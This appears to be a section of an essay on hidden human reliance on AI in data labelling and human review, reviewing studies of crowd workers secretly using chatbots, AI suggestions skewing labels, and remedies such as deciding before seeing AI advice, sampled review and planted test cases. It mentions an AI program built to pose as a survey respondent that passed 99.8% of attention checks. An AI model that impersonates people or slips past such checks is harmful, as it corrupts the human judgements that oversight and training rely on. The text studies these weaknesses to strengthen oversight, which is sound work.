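Hidden reliance can also affect AI systems before anyone uses them. Companies pay people to label data and to say which of two AI answers is better, then train models on those judgements. They use similar ratings to decide whether a model is good enough. The survey of agent failures cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation. If a rater secretly relies on a chatbot, the company mistakes another model's opinion for a person's.

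The first well-known estimate, now mainly of historical interest, comes from *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West hired 44 people on the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts. Using keystroke records and software that recognises AI-written text, they estimated that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model. The sample was tiny, and ChatGPT was almost perfectly suited to the task.

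In a follow-up study, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2025), Veselovsky and colleagues estimated AI use at about 30% on a similar task. Asking workers not to use AI and making it inconvenient, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut that use by about half. Summaries by workers who had been asked not to use AI contained fewer of the essential keywords, so an employer who wants human-written summaries may have to accept worse ones.

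Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues concluded in 2026 that AI-assisted submissions in online research are rare. This needn't contradict the earlier figures, because tasks and platforms differ. People paid to summarize a text may be tempted to paste it into a chatbot, while many online studies take only a few clicks, and platforms screen participants differently. None of these studies covers the professional raters whom AI companies hire to judge difficult answers, and there appears to be no published rate of AI use among them.

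The evidence is better on how AI suggestions affect people's labels. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) collected over 7,000 labels from 410 people on subjective questions and showed some of them a language model's suggestions. The suggestions made people more confident but not faster. People tended to adopt them, which changed the distribution of labels. Language models graded against those labels scored significantly higher than they did against labels that people had made alone.

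These suggestions were part of the experiment, so the researchers could see their effect. If raters had got the suggestions from their own chatbots, the company would have seen higher scores and could easily have concluded that its model had improved. It might also have noticed its raters agreeing with each other more often, which companies usually take as a sign of careful work.

Companies typically mix in questions with known answers to catch raters who click at random, but this does little to catch raters who copy a chatbot, because a chatbot usually gets such questions right. Westwood (2025), in *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, built an AI program that posed as a survey respondent and passed 99.8% of attention checks. To catch raters who copy a chatbot, a company would need questions that popular chatbots get wrong and careful people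 get right, and would have to replace them whenever the chatbots improved.

### Do the remedies work?

The best-studied remedy is to make people think before they see the AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) asked 199 people to replace an ingredient in a meal to cut its carbohydrates, with help from an AI system that was sometimes wrong. Some had to decide first and could then revise their choice, while others had to wait for the advice or ask for it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with simply showing the AI's answer and an explanation. But people disliked the designs that worked best, and the benefit was greater for those who enjoy thinking hard.

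Professionals may respond less selectively. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a view before seeing the AI's findings agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Forming a view early can protect people from bad advice but also make them stubborn. A common objection to recording a view first is that it takes longer, but it did not in this study.

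This remedy fails if reviewers secretly ask a chatbot before they record their first view. To check for this, the agency could have a few reviewers work on a sample of planted cases under supervision and without their phones, then compare their catch rate with the rate in ordinary work. Ghanem recommends regular unaided practice anyway, so that people don't lose the skills they need to check the machine.

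Lumbroso cites experiments in which explanations made people more willing to accept AI answers, whether right or wrong. Giving readers something they could check, such as a source, helped more. He suggests recording what would have changed each decision. Ruth might write, "I would have refused if page 7 had shown no rests." A second reader can test that by giving her a similar file without the rests. If she still awards the benefit, her stated reason wasn't the real one. Lumbroso supports the idea mainly with examples from his own work, so it needs a controlled trial.

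Another proposal is to let the AI act within limits and have people check a sample of its actions instead of approving each one. Ghanem hypothesizes that this will catch more errors where the volume of work is high, but the result depends on how the sample is chosen. Suppose a reviewer has eight hours to check 1,000 cases, 100 of which contain errors. If she checks every case, she has 29 seconds for each, and if she catches 10% of the errors at that speed, she catches ten. If she instead spends nearly five minutes on each of 100 random cases, and catches 80% of the roughly ten errors among them, she catches eight. Sampling would do better here only if she could pick the riskier cases, or if the eight errors led her to a fault that the agency could fix everywhere. It is also a poor choice where nobody can undo a mistake.

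The most encouraging recent result comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026), which followed 802 software developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer did double, which gave reviewers far more work, but the share that the firm later reversed didn't rise. We would expect that share to rise if reviewers had started approving obviously broken code.

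The result is less reassuring about subtle faults. When the number of changes doubles, a constant reversal rate still means twice as many reversals. Developers also can't reverse mistakes that nobody notices, and the people overseeing a coding agent in the 36-person experiment missed the defects that caused no visible trouble. The firm could learn more by planting a few such defects in code that can't reach its customers and counting how many its reviewers stop.
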